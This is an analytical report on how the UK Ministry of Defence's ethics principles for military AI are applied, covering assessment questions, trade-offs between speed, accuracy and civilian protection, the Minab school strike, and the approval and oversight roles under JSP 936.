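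| Reliability | Does it miss fewer than 10% of military vehicles on farmland in daylight? | An independent trial | It missed 18 of 300, on many days and at many sites | It missed 2 of 30, all on one afternoon |
| Reliability | What does it do at dusk or in snow? | Trials outside its intended conditions | In all 60 trials it hid its flags and warned the analyst | Analysts have orders not to use it then |

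The failing answers could all be true, but some describe effort instead of results. For example, all the analysts may complete a course without anyone testing whether they can spot a wrong flag. Others give only an average, and an overall error rate of 2% could include a rate of 40% for water tankers.

The small reliability trial fails despite a miss rate under 7%, because software that misses 10% of vehicles would still miss two or fewer out of 30 about 41% of the time, even in independent trials.

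A failed answer need not end the project. If the software flags too many tankers, the supplier could improve it, or the brigade could hide flags on vehicles of that shape and accept that it will miss some fuel trucks. The question's owner must record which remedy the team chose and arrange a new test. The supplier's chief engineer could own the tanker question. The commander should own the question about how headquarters uses reports, because no engineer can control that.

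The thresholds also depend on how headquarters uses the reports. If it began ordering strikes based on them, accepting 5 wrong flags out of 50 would be alarming, and the team would have to repeat the whole assessment.

### Who should interpret the principles

Setting a limit such as 5% or 10% is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because the limit determines how much risk other people bear. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, argue that an independent board should make such choices. It would include experts in AI, ethics and law, as well as representatives of the armed forces, suppliers and civil society, including groups such as the Red Cross that can speak for civilians.

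They give two main reasons. Engineers left to interpret a principle can choose whichever meaning is most convenient. An institution can also pass difficult moral decisions down to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them, which Taddeo and colleagues call "ethics devolution". In the vehicle case, a junior developer could end up deciding how many farmers' vehicles the army may wrongly flag.

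In the first of three steps, the board would divide the system's life into stages and identify who is accountable and what could go wrong at each one. In Taddeo and colleagues' example, the stages are procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. They add procurement to an existing model because some ethical mistakes happen when an organisation decides what to buy.

Next, the board would interpret each principle by its purpose. Taddeo and colleagues compare the principles to a constitution, which is also brief, general and open to interpretation, and consider five ways judges read constitutions. Reading only the words or their immediate context can defeat a principle's aim. The drafters' intentions carry less weight than a parliament's would, because no legislature passed these principles. There is also no body of earlier rulings to compare. The remaining method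 is to read a principle in light of the values it protects, which lawyers call teleological interpretation.

Human-centricity requires that people assess and consider a system's effects on humans. Because its purpose is respect for the people affected, the assessment must be early and thorough enough to change the design. A page headed "Effects on civilians" would satisfy the literal wording even if it came too late or had too little detail to do that.

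The board would turn that purpose into conditions that a project must meet before moving to the next stage. For human-centricity in procurement, Taddeo and colleagues suggest four:

- an analysis of ethical risks, with an effective plan to reduce them;
- an analysis showing that the benefits justify any intrusion on people's rights;
- evidence that the proposed system is more sustainable than the alternatives;
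- evidence that the supplier is open, keeps traceable records and has no history of withholding necessary information.

In the last step, the board would decide how to balance competing principles, partly by setting stricter thresholds for more dangerous uses. It would not have to examine every purchase, because low-risk systems could follow a standard set of requirements.

Reading a principle by its purpose is a clear improvement on reading it literally, and the four conditions are far more specific than the original text. But Taddeo and colleagues offer the conditions only as hypothetical examples, and the conditions still need thresholds. A supplier could meet the first with a weak analysis unless the board defined what makes a plan effective. Taddeo and colleagues also want the members to look for rules that everyone affected could accept as fair, but a drone manufacturer and a humanitarian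 organisation may never agree on an acceptable number of wrongful flags, so the board would need a voting rule or a deadline.

The UK Ministry of Defence has shown interest in the idea but has not adopted it. An official called the proposal "a useful vision" and confirmed that the board would have greater decision-making powers than the panel, according to the January 2024 minutes in the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024). The campaign group Drone Wars reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

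### Trade-offs for the authors of guidance

Whether a board or the ministry's own staff writes the questions, the writers have to make choices that favour some values over others. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI governance and identified five areas where such choices arise.

One choice is how many stages to divide a system's life into. With only three, a team might assess the vehicle software at design and deployment but not when choosing its training images. With 30, the same questions would come up so often that people would start copying their earlier answers.

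The army also has to decide how much say to give outsiders. It could consult former residents of a war zone and then write the questions itself, or it could let those residents help decide what counts as an acceptable answer. Sharing the decision gives the result more legitimacy, but it takes longer and may require the army to reveal secrets.

For software that could contribute to an attack, the ministry needs accountability both before and after deployment. Checks beforehand are better for making a team comply with the principles, while reports afterwards are better for informing the public but come too late for anyone the system has already harmed.

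Audits can be internal or external. Internal auditors know the system and can see more of it, but external auditors are more impartial, and outsiders have little reason to trust an organisation that audits itself. Auditors must also decide how far to rely on numbers. Blanchard and colleagues warn that purely quantitative measures are likely to produce superficial compliance. The vehicle assessment is open to this criticism, because a supplier judged on its error rate for tractors might improve that figure and neglect a type of vehicle that nobody listed. An auditor should therefore also watch analysts at work and ask them which flags they have learned to ignore.

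The last trade-off is between openness and secrecy. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a ministry that cannot publish certain information could still publish its criteria for withholding it. This modest step would let outsiders object to criteria that kept embarrassing results secret along with sensitive ones.

### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Some critics doubt that better questions will change much. A busy team can learn which answers satisfy an assessor, and a completed form may make a bad system look safe. The ministry's panel agreed in September 2024 that the cards and the principles they support should not become a box-ticking exercise.

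Some evidence supports the worry. In a 2018 study cited by Taddeo and colleagues, McNamara and colleagues gave software engineering students and professional developers a series of ethical scenarios. Seeing a code of ethics beforehand made no statistically significant difference to their responses. But the participants only read the code, and did not have to produce test results for an assessor who could reject them. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on lists of principles than against assessments that require proof.

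Defenders reply that questions make people discuss problems while they can still change the design. Dstl argues that adding ethics late causes delays and extra costs, which is plausible. If the brigade's team notices before training that it has no pictures of water tankers, it can collect some in a week, but if it notices only after deployment, it may have to withdraw the software. In practice, DSTG's exercise revealed the gaps in accountability policy while the command system was still imaginary.

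The reply is less convincing about records. A written answer can help an inquiry establish what a team knew and who accepted the risk, but only if it contains something an investigator can check, such as "we tested on seven clips". "The data are of appropriate quality" would be useless after an accident. Teams also have to keep their failed answers. If a log contains only the final passes, nobody can tell that the supplier changed the threshold after the first trial.

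Spot checks would make writing empty paperwork riskier. If 3 of the 10 answers in the vehicle assessment lacked proper evidence, an inspector who asked for the raw data behind 3 randomly chosen answers would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of the unsupported answers. The inspector should come from outside the project and have the authority to send the assessment back.

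## Conflicts between the principles

Even when good evidence supports every answer in an assessment, the team may be able to improve one answer only by making another worse. Analysts who have longer to check a target have more control over the decision, but the target may drive away in the meantime. A ministry that publishes a system's weaknesses helps the public judge the system but also makes it easier for an enemy to exploit. Measures of fairness can conflict within a single principle, as in the example of the two districts, but the conflicts below are between principles, or between a principle and military need.

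### Speed and human control

The ministry gives a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons as an example of when waiting for approval could lead to deaths. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so if the ship's radar detects it 35 kilometres away, it arrives in about 20 seconds. If the defences need 12 seconds to aim, fire and hit it at a safe distance, the crew have 8 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and decide.

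The crew can instead decide beforehand what the weapon may attack. A rule that it may fire on its own only at objects flying faster than 1,000 metres a second would exclude every airliner. It would also exclude slower cruise missiles, but one flying at 300 metres a second takes about two minutes to cover the same distance, so a person has time to approve the shot. Advance limits work well here because the threats that leave no time for approval are also the easiest to tell apart from civilian aircraft. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that automatic air defences have been in use for more than 20 years and that the UK operates one called Phalanx. According to one report it cites, 89 countries had them.

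A farmer's lorry and an army lorry move at the same speed, and no simple rule distinguishes them. The UK Ministry of Defence argues in its 2022 policy that AI can make operations much faster and more accurate without taking over "problematic levels of discretion or judgement".

Some officials want to go further and make human involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop". His reason, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, is that adversaries will not follow the same rules. The existing policy already lets a ship fire without live approval, within limits that people have set. Only a weapon without such limits would require a new policy,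 and the hypersonic example does not support one.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The same conflict arises on a much larger scale in the Digital Targeting Web, a British initiative to link sensors, the people who decide on attacks, and weapons across all the armed forces. The government announced it in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion. According to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, the government committed itself to a basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. By 2030 it is meant to let British forces act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries". The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* lists "making decisions faster" among its challenges.

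People still make the decisions in the ministry's public examples. POST describes one in which a ship detects enemy drones approaching an island base and destroys some of them. The web passes data about the rest to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) found a different emphasis in the project's slides, which RUSI dates to an industry day in March 2026. The strategic principles in the slides included "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

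The first slogan could describe harmless software that copies coordinates from one screen to another so that nobody has to retype them. It could also describe a drone that inspects a target found by satellite and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. Tollast and colleagues mention that possibility and point out that it would involve no person.

If only the cases that the software marks as doubtful count as exceptions for human review, people will never see its confident mistakes, such as a water tanker that it labels a fuel truck with 95% confidence. People should therefore also review a random sample of the confident cases, and every proposed attack on a person or on a building that civilians might use.

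Tollast and colleagues reject the second slogan. They argue that safeguards are extra steps and so cannot speed up targeting. That is true of a check on an individual strike, but not of all safeguards. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence argues that good assurance removes "uncertainty and hesitancy", so that people can use AI tools faster. For example, a commander who knows that independent testers have tried the software on farmland can spend less time deciding whether to trust it there.

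The problem with the rule that ethics must accelerate tempo is the word "must". A legal adviser who stops a strike on a hospital fails under this rule because the operation slows down, even though the army employs legal advisers to stop such strikes.

The military case for speed is that a target can move before a strike is approved. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and leave within five minutes. If approval takes 15, the strike hits an empty field and the launcher fires at a town the next day. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, argues that a war against an equal opponent would overwhelm NATO's targeting system, which needs to handle hundreds of strikes a day and give commanders authority in advance. Hart is a retired air vice-marshal whose listed employer is Oracle, a company that sells cloud computing, but the point about numbers does not depend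 on his authority. Tollast and colleagues agree that ministers used to approving individual counter-terrorism strikes could not do so in a large war, and that junior commanders would have to decide. They want ministers to set more precise limits beforehand, much as the ship's crew does.

Several officers and officials made a weaker argument to Tollast and colleagues, that legal and ethical safeguards are an unacceptable risk because the enemy does not feel bound by them. Britain still has duties to civilians when its enemy commits crimes, and a mistaken strike is no more useful against such an enemy.

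Arguments for speed often confuse the time between finding a target and attacking it with the number of targets an army handles in a day. The first matters for a launcher that can escape during a 15-minute delay. On the second, Tollast and colleagues quote a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If an analyst spent 20 minutes checking each one, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If each check took 20 seconds, as one officer said of Lavender, two or three analysts could do it all. Adding analysts cannot remove the delay that lets the launcher escape, but it can let an army check thousands of targets properly. An army that cuts those posts because software has made them look unnecessary is doing so to save money, not because the pace of war requires it.

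Faster targeting may not win a war. Tollast and colleagues warn that an army whose units all strike whatever they find may wear the enemy down without defeating it, and may waste scarce missiles on decoys that imitate radios or radars.

### Speed and checking: the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested whether checks could keep pace with rapid strikes. There were nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to some reports, or about one every 48 seconds. During the war, a US strike hit a school in Minab. The cause is still disputed, and some claims about it are much better supported than others.

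| Claim | What supports or disputes it |
|---|---|
| The strike killed well over 100 people, most of them children | Accounts agree on this but not on the number |
| The intelligence was out of date | Press reports citing US officials |
| People ignored warnings and relied too heavily on AI | Press reports citing US officials |
| Palantir's Maven targeting software was at fault | Palantir says there is no evidence for this |
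| Anthropic's Claude model, which Maven reportedly ran at the time, contributed | Unknown; Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role it had, if any |

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120, summarises press reports about the cause, and notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) includes Palantir's denial, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) includes Anthropic's statement. Tollast and colleagues, quoted in the UK Defence Journal, put the toll at more than 150 people and note that the strike has been attributed to human error.

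"Human error" and "AI error" may describe the same event. If a record still listed the building as a military site, a person using a paper file would have been as likely to make the mistake as a program. The program's effect would then be to speed up the strikes. If 1% of the records on a target list are out of date, an army that strikes 1,000 of those targets in a day makes about 10 such mistakes before anyone can learn from the first. At 50 strikes a day, the same 10 mistakes would take 20 days, and the army would have a reason to stop after the first and check the remaining records.

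The argument about the rocket launcher does not apply to buildings, because they do not move. If planners had put the site on a list before the war, they had time to look at a recent photograph. Checking 1,000 sites at 10 minutes each takes about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. Software could also block any target whose latest image is older than a set limit until somebody has looked at a new one, which would delay only those targets.

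The law supports this distinction. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) explains that commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that what is feasible depends on the situation. A headquarters attacking planned targets when it chooses must be more certain than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. By the same reasoning, a headquarters that has chosen to strike every 48 seconds should not be able to use that pace to excuse skipping a check.

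Sari and Evans also identify a dilemma for any army that uses AI to recommend targets. If staff manually review all the information behind each recommendation, they return to human speed and lose much of the reason for using the software. If the commander attacks without adequate reassurance that the software meets the legal standard, the decision is "no better than flipping a coin". Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on other people's expert work, which allows a middle course. Testers can establish beforehand how well the software recognises buildings, so that staff can concentrate on the facts that change after testing, chiefly how old the information is and who is inside the building now.

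At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab is consistent with that warning but does not prove it. The Pentagon had also cut the offices that worked on protecting civilians, and Tollast and colleagues find it hard to separate the effects of those cuts from the effects of the technology. They add that there is little public data on whether recent campaigns included enough checks. An inquiry could settle much of this by publishing the date of the last image of the school and how many minutes anyone spent on it.

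### Accuracy and explanation

The principles of reliability and understanding would often conflict if the most accurate software were also the hardest to explain, as many engineers assume. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that when data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as a lorry's age and mileage, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

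In one of Rudin's examples, three short rules based only on age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as the COMPAS software. She expects such results more generally because, when data are limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The case for simple models is persuasive for some defence software. An army that wants to predict which lorries will break down could use a rule such as "inspect the engine if it has overheated twice since its last service". A mechanic can understand the rule and notice when a faulty thermometer has triggered it. A supplier offering an opaque program for the same job should have to show how much more accurate it is than the best simple model.

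Drone footage is harder, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network can support the label "fuel truck" by showing a similar fuel tank from its training images. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, found in *This Looks Like That* (2019) that these networks lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when identifying birds. However, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that a network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. Ordinary image compression that people barely notice could change the network's comparisons considerably.

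People may also miss a model's mistakes even when they can follow how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large errors, possibly because they had too much information.

A team choosing between an opaque model and a more readable but less accurate one should compare the results analysts achieve with each. Suppose the opaque model mislabels 4% of vehicles and analysts catch a quarter of its mistakes, leaving 3% mislabelled. If the readable model mislabels 5% but analysts catch half of its mistakes, 2.5% stay mislabelled. Analysts then get better results with the readable model, as long as they do not also reject more of its correct labels. If they catch only a third of its mistakes,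 3.3% stay mislabelled and the opaque model is better. Accuracy and explanation conflict in some of these cases but not others, and the ministry can find out which case it has only through a trial with analysts.

### Openness and security

If an army publishes a system's limits, the enemy learns how to defeat it. If the army announced that its vehicle recogniser works poorly at dusk, the enemy would move its convoys at dusk. If it announced that the software hides flags on water tankers, the enemy would carry fuel in them. Using water tankers this way would be worse for civilians, because the army would have more reason to treat every water tanker as a target.

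The UK Ministry of Defence has promised to be as open as security allows. Read strictly, this promise puts security ahead of openness whenever the two conflict. How open the ministry must be therefore depends on how much information is actually dangerous to release, and people tend to exaggerate the danger when the information is also embarrassing.

| Information | Use to an enemy | Use to the public |
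|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles the software confuses | High: suggests a disguise | High, but an independent reviewer with clearance could judge it |
| Light and weather in which it fails | High: suggests when to move | Moderate |
| Deaths and injuries from mistaken strikes | Low: the enemy can often see the results | High |
| How old the information on a building may be before somebody must recheck it | Low for buildings, which cannot move | High: would have been central to judging Minab |
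| Who may approve an attack, by rank | Low | High |

Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers of military AI should aim for something similar, since an enemy may capture the software anyway, but they cannot fully achieve it. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but removing a flaw that a recognition model has learned, such as one in how it handles tankers, may take months of new data and testing.

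Delayed publication is a partial solution. Once engineers have corrected a weakness and every unit has the new version, the ministry could publish the old weakness because it would be much less useful to an enemy. Parliament could set a default period, after which officials would have to justify keeping a test report secret. Neither security nor the delay justifies hiding a known weakness from British operators, who need to know about it to refuse a bad strike.

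### Soldiers and civilians

A warning system that flags more vehicles can protect soldiers better but endanger more civilians. Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles approaching a base, of which 50 are hostile. It gives each vehicle a score and flags those above a threshold that the army chooses.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles found | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
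| Hostile vehicles missed | 2 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 34% | 68% |

The stricter threshold spares 76 civilian vehicles a wrongful flag and misses 8 more hostile ones. If *H* is the expected harm from missing a hostile vehicle and *C* is the expected harm from wrongly flagging a civilian one, the lower threshold is better when:

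8*H* > 76*C*, or *H* > 9.5*C*

The choice of threshold depends partly on what happens after a flag. If a flag only makes a guard look through binoculars, *C* is close to zero and the army should use the lower threshold. If a flag can lead to an attack, *C* is much larger. Suppose that 1 in 20 wrongful flags leads to an attack that kills two civilians, and that 1 in 4 missed vehicles reaches the base and kills two soldiers. On average, the lower threshold then saves 4 soldiers but leads to 7.6 civilian deaths. It is the better choice only for somebody who counts a soldier's life as worth at least 1.9 civilian lives.

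None of the five principles specifies that number. Human-centricity requires the team to consider both groups, bias and harm mitigation requires it to reduce unintended harm to both, and reliability requires it to meet whatever target somebody has set. A team could use the principles to defend either threshold.

Philosophers have argued directly about the number. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argue that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to civilians outside its control who live among terrorists, because a soldier is a citizen in uniform and often a conscript. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer reply in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009) that soldiers should take the same care around foreign civilians as they would around their own. Margalit and Walzer have the better argument in the case of the base, because the drivers have not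 threatened anyone and the army is imposing a new risk on them. Their view rules out the factor of 1.9, though it does not require soldiers to accept unlimited danger.

The army can often improve its options by adding a second step. Suppose it uses the lower threshold and an analyst examines each of the 143 flags, clearing 90% of the civilian vehicles and mistakenly clearing 5% of the hostile ones. About 46 hostile vehicles and 10 civilian ones remain flagged, which is more hostile vehicles and fewer civilian ones than with the stricter threshold alone. At five minutes per flag, however, the analysts need about 12 hours, and a car bomb may reach the gate before anyone examines its flag. The conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians is now one between accuracy and speed, which more analysts or a longer approach road could ease.

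### Ways to settle a conflict

People care about all five principles, and how much they care about each depends on how much of it is at stake. Ranking the principles and always following the higher one would be simpler, but it would lead to bad decisions. If human control always came before reliability, a ship's crew would have to wait for approval even as a missile arrived. If reliability always came first, an army could remove a human operator whenever this reduced errors slightly.

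Four other methods are more promising. They give different results for the warning system if its flags can lead to attacks. All the figures are invented, and the vehicle counts in the first three rows come from the example of the base.

| Design | Time per decision | Hostile vehicles found, of 50 | Civilian vehicles wrongly reported, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no check | 10 seconds | 48 | 95 |
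| Stricter threshold, no check | 10 seconds | 40 | 19 |
| Lower threshold, analyst's check | 5 minutes | 46 | 10 |
| Lower threshold, analyst's check and second source | 40 minutes | 43 | 2 |

Under the *legal limits first* method, the team removes every unlawful option before weighing anything. Sari and Evans describe legal compliance as a "non-negotiable baseline", and note that the law presumes a person is a civilian when too much doubt remains. The first design fails, at least where there is time to check, because two-thirds of its flags are wrong. The second is less clear because, as Sari and Evans observe, there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. At 68%, the second design falls below all three, but these figures only illustrate the disagreement.

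The method is indispensable, but the law settles fewer questions than it seems to. According to Sari and Evans, the section of JSP 936 that covers ethics and law has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires of particular systems. Otherwise, a company may build a system that the ministry later has to redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law.

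For every principle, the team can set a minimum standard that no benefit elsewhere can offset. If the system must find at least 42 hostile vehicles, wrongly report no more than 15 civilian ones and take no longer than 15 minutes, only the third design passes. Minimum standards protect small groups well, because a large gain for others cannot outweigh a breach. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. If the time limit were 45 minutes, the fourth design would pass too, and the standards would not help the team choose between the two. If the limit were one minute, no design would pass, and the team would have to abandon the project or lower a standard.

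The team can give each effect a weight and choose the design with the best total. Moving from the third design to the fourth spares 8 civilian vehicles but misses 3 more hostile ones. Ignoring the delay, the move is worthwhile when 8*C* > 3*H*, where *C* is the weight given to sparing a civilian vehicle and *H* is the weight given to missing a hostile one. Anyone who disagrees can point to the weight they would change, but a numerical weight can make a guess look like a measurement. Sari and Evans also reject the idea that a formula can settle whether an attack is proportionate, because the judgement depends on context and compares values that have no common measure.

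Under *case-by-case judgement*, a responsible person considers the particular situation and records the reasons for their choice. The fourth design is best if the vehicles are parked at a depot, where 40 minutes does no harm, but useless if they are driving towards the base. This approach lets the person take account of facts that no formula anticipated, but a tired or ambitious officer can also use it to reach the answer they wanted.

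These methods work best in sequence. The law and then minimum standards rule out some options. Weighing shows what is at stake in choosing between the rest, and a named person then decides and records the reasons.

The UK Ministry of Defence puts most emphasis on judgement. JSP 936 tells teams they will need "a balancing and judgement exercise" between the principles, and that a good result will look different in each case. It also allows trade-offs between ethical risks and operational effectiveness. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must ensure that the risks of these trade-offs are identified and managed, but the directive does not limit how much of a principle a team may give up for operational effectiveness.

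The directive plays down this conflict by suggesting that ethics and effectiveness coincide in the end, because responsible development produces more robust and effective systems. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the European think tank cep, similarly argues that avoiding targeting errors saves resources and protects a country's credibility. A missile that mistakenly hits a school does waste resources, but the fourth design still finds three fewer hostile vehicles than the third. A team that expects ethics and effectiveness always to coincide will be badly prepared when they conflict.

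The duty to record reasons also does not extend to what a team gave up. Teams should record why they chose AI over existing technology when a component carries major or higher risk, and senior leaders must keep proportionate evidence of their decisions about ethical risk. For the warning system, a useful record would name the designs the team rejected, the civilian and military harm it expected from each, the weight it gave to each kind of harm, and a date for comparing those expectations with what happened.

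### Whether unranked principles can justify anything

The technology ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on broad principles can hide deep disagreement about what they require. A stronger objection is that if nobody has ranked the principles, a team can choose what it wants to do and then emphasise whichever principle supports that choice.

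The two thresholds show this. A team can justify the lower one on the grounds of the soldiers' safety, or the stricter one on the grounds of the drivers' safety, and truthfully claim in either case to have balanced the principles.

JSP 936 sets some requirements that balancing cannot override. Nobody may use a system without clear lines of responsibility, and a team must safely halt a system that is causing severe harm until people can manage the risk. Whatever weight each principle is given, balancing also rules out any design that is worse than an available alternative in every way that matters. When there are five minutes to spare, this rules out using the stricter threshold without an analyst's check, because the check both finds more hostile vehicles and spares more civilians.

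Mittelstadt's own explanation of why principles fail is more useful than the stronger objection. He compares AI with medicine, which also relies on a few broad principles. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient, have a long professional tradition, know proven ways to put their principles into practice, and can lose their licence for misconduct. He argues that AI developers have no equivalent of any of these. The armed forces are closer to medicine in some respects, since officers have a professional tradition, military law and courts that can punish them. This is not true of their suppliers, and Sari and Evans point out that industry has no duty under the law of armed conflict to ensure that its products comply with it. A soldier's duty to the driver of an approaching car is also much less settled than a doctor's duty to a patient.

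The ministry could make its decisions more consistent by comparing new trade-offs with recorded ones, as courts compare new cases with old ones. Each choice implies how heavily a team weighed one harm against another, even if nobody stated it. A team that chose the lower threshold acted as if missing a hostile vehicle were at least 9.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging a civilian one. If another team, whose flags have the same consequences, gives up 10 detections to avoid 40 wrongful flags, it acts as if a miss were at most 4 times as bad. Both teams may have followed the directive, but they cannot both be right unless their situations differ in a way that justifies the different weights. A reviewer comparing the two records could ask the teams to identify that difference.

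## Approval, oversight and whether the principles bind

To compare two teams' trade-offs, a reviewer needs the authority to see both records and reject one. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, who can approve a system depends on how much ethical risk it carries.

### From risk rating to approval

A team rates each use of AI by how serious and how likely the possible harm is. The rating determines who must approve the project.

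| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

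Whether a project goes to the central committees normally depends on its cost. Under JSP 936, even a cheap program may have to go to them, or to ministers, if its ethical risk is high enough.

A single rating can hide rare disasters. If a team scores severity and likelihood from one to five and multiplies them, software that mishandles expenses claims every week (1 × 5) gets the same rating as software that might cause one mistaken strike in 20 years (5 × 1). The public part of the directive does not include the scoring method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry avoids this problem.

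Systems that use AI in physical attacks, and those that are novel or contentious, receive "special attention". Teams must refer them to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". This could mean that teams must refer every weapon with AI, or only those with a high enough risk rating. If only those, a targeting aid rated moderate might never be examined outside the organisation that wants it. The ministry should require teams to refer every weapon with AI, because otherwise a low rating would be enough to avoid special attention.

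Approval can also lapse. The duty to halt a harmful system extends to cases where serious harm is imminent or there is a risk of catastrophe. It covers development as well as use, so it could stop a project that has not yet hurt anyone. However, the ministry does not specify who must order the halt. During an operation, a junior officer will find it hard to withdraw a system that the commander relies on. Naming a post in advance, like the duty officer who could switch off the vehicle software in the worked assessment, would make the rule easier to apply.

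### How confidence in safeguards lowers the level

The ministry sets the level of approval by residual risk, which it defines as the risk that remains if safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is sensible because, if the ministry used the risk before safeguards, every dangerous system would need approval at the highest level however well its designers had controlled it, and teams would gain nothing by adding safeguards. But the definition assumes that the safeguards work, which is often in doubt.

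Suppose a targeting aid would cause 20 mistaken strikes a year without safeguards, and that anything expected to cause more than one a year needs approval from outside the Army. The team expects analysts to catch 90% of the mistakes and a second source of intelligence to catch 90% of the rest:

20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 mistaken strikes a year

The Army can therefore approve the system itself. In the field, hurried analysts catch only 60% of the mistakes, and the second source, which relies on the same old records as the software, catches half of the rest:

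20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 mistaken strikes a year

The real risk is 20 times the estimate, so the decision should have gone to a higher level. The team may only have been optimistic, not dishonest, but the prospect of a quicker local decision gives it a reason to underestimate the risk. A senior official might have questioned the two 90% figures, but because of those figures the project never reached one.

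The ministry could keep residual risk as the basis for approval and use the risk before safeguards to decide who checks the team's estimate. It already recommends an independent check on the ethics work of large or ethically risky projects. Making that check compulsory whenever the risk before safeguards is high would solve much of the problem. The checker should count a safeguard only if somebody has tested it with the people who will operate it, for instance by planting wrong flags among real ones.

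Estimates also improve when people compare them with what happened. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody can discover, for example, that a system expected to cause one mistaken strike every five years has caused four in its first year.

### What a RAISO does

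By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had named their Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a review of the system's first year. They included the three armed services, the UK Hydrographic Office and AWE Nuclear Security Technologies.

A RAISO must ensure that the organisation has suitable processes for applying each principle, trains its staff and can escalate problems to senior staff. Project leaders must tell the RAISO about any project with "medium or high" risk. Those words do not match the five official ratings, so project leaders have to assume that "medium" means "moderate".

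The Ministry of Defence describes the RAISO's role as "strategic and facilitative". RAISOs do not build, test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring any particular one. For the brigade's vehicle software, the RAISO would ensure that somebody competent ran the trial and that bad results reached the right people, but others would judge whether the software missed 18 of 300 vehicles or 35.

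The RAISO's title may therefore suggest more power over individual systems than the officer has. A RAISO has the best chance of stopping a system when it comes from elsewhere, because the RAISO must accept the risk of a system transferred from another defence organisation and be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. For a system developed and used within one organisation, JSP 936 requires the RAISO to ensure proper assurance but gives the officer no explicit veto.

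RAISOs are also senior leaders of the organisations they oversee. This gives them the authority to change how people work, but they may share responsibility for delivering the projects that a strict reading of the principles would delay.

Each organisation's executive board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by "auditable evidence", but the directive does not require anyone to audit that evidence.

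### The October 2025 review

*Laying the Groundwork* summarises the first of these statements. The Ministry of Defence calls its use of responsible AI practices "formative". It reports that several organisations had updated their internal policies in response to JSP 936, and that more than half had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics. Some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work, and a minority said they were not yet using AI.

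Some units had appointed more junior Responsible AI Officers, modelled on the people who run safety programmes, to pass on guidance, report incidents and alert the RAISO to serious problems. This arrangement is promising because an analyst who notices that the software keeps flagging tankers is more likely to tell a nearby colleague than a senior leader at headquarters.

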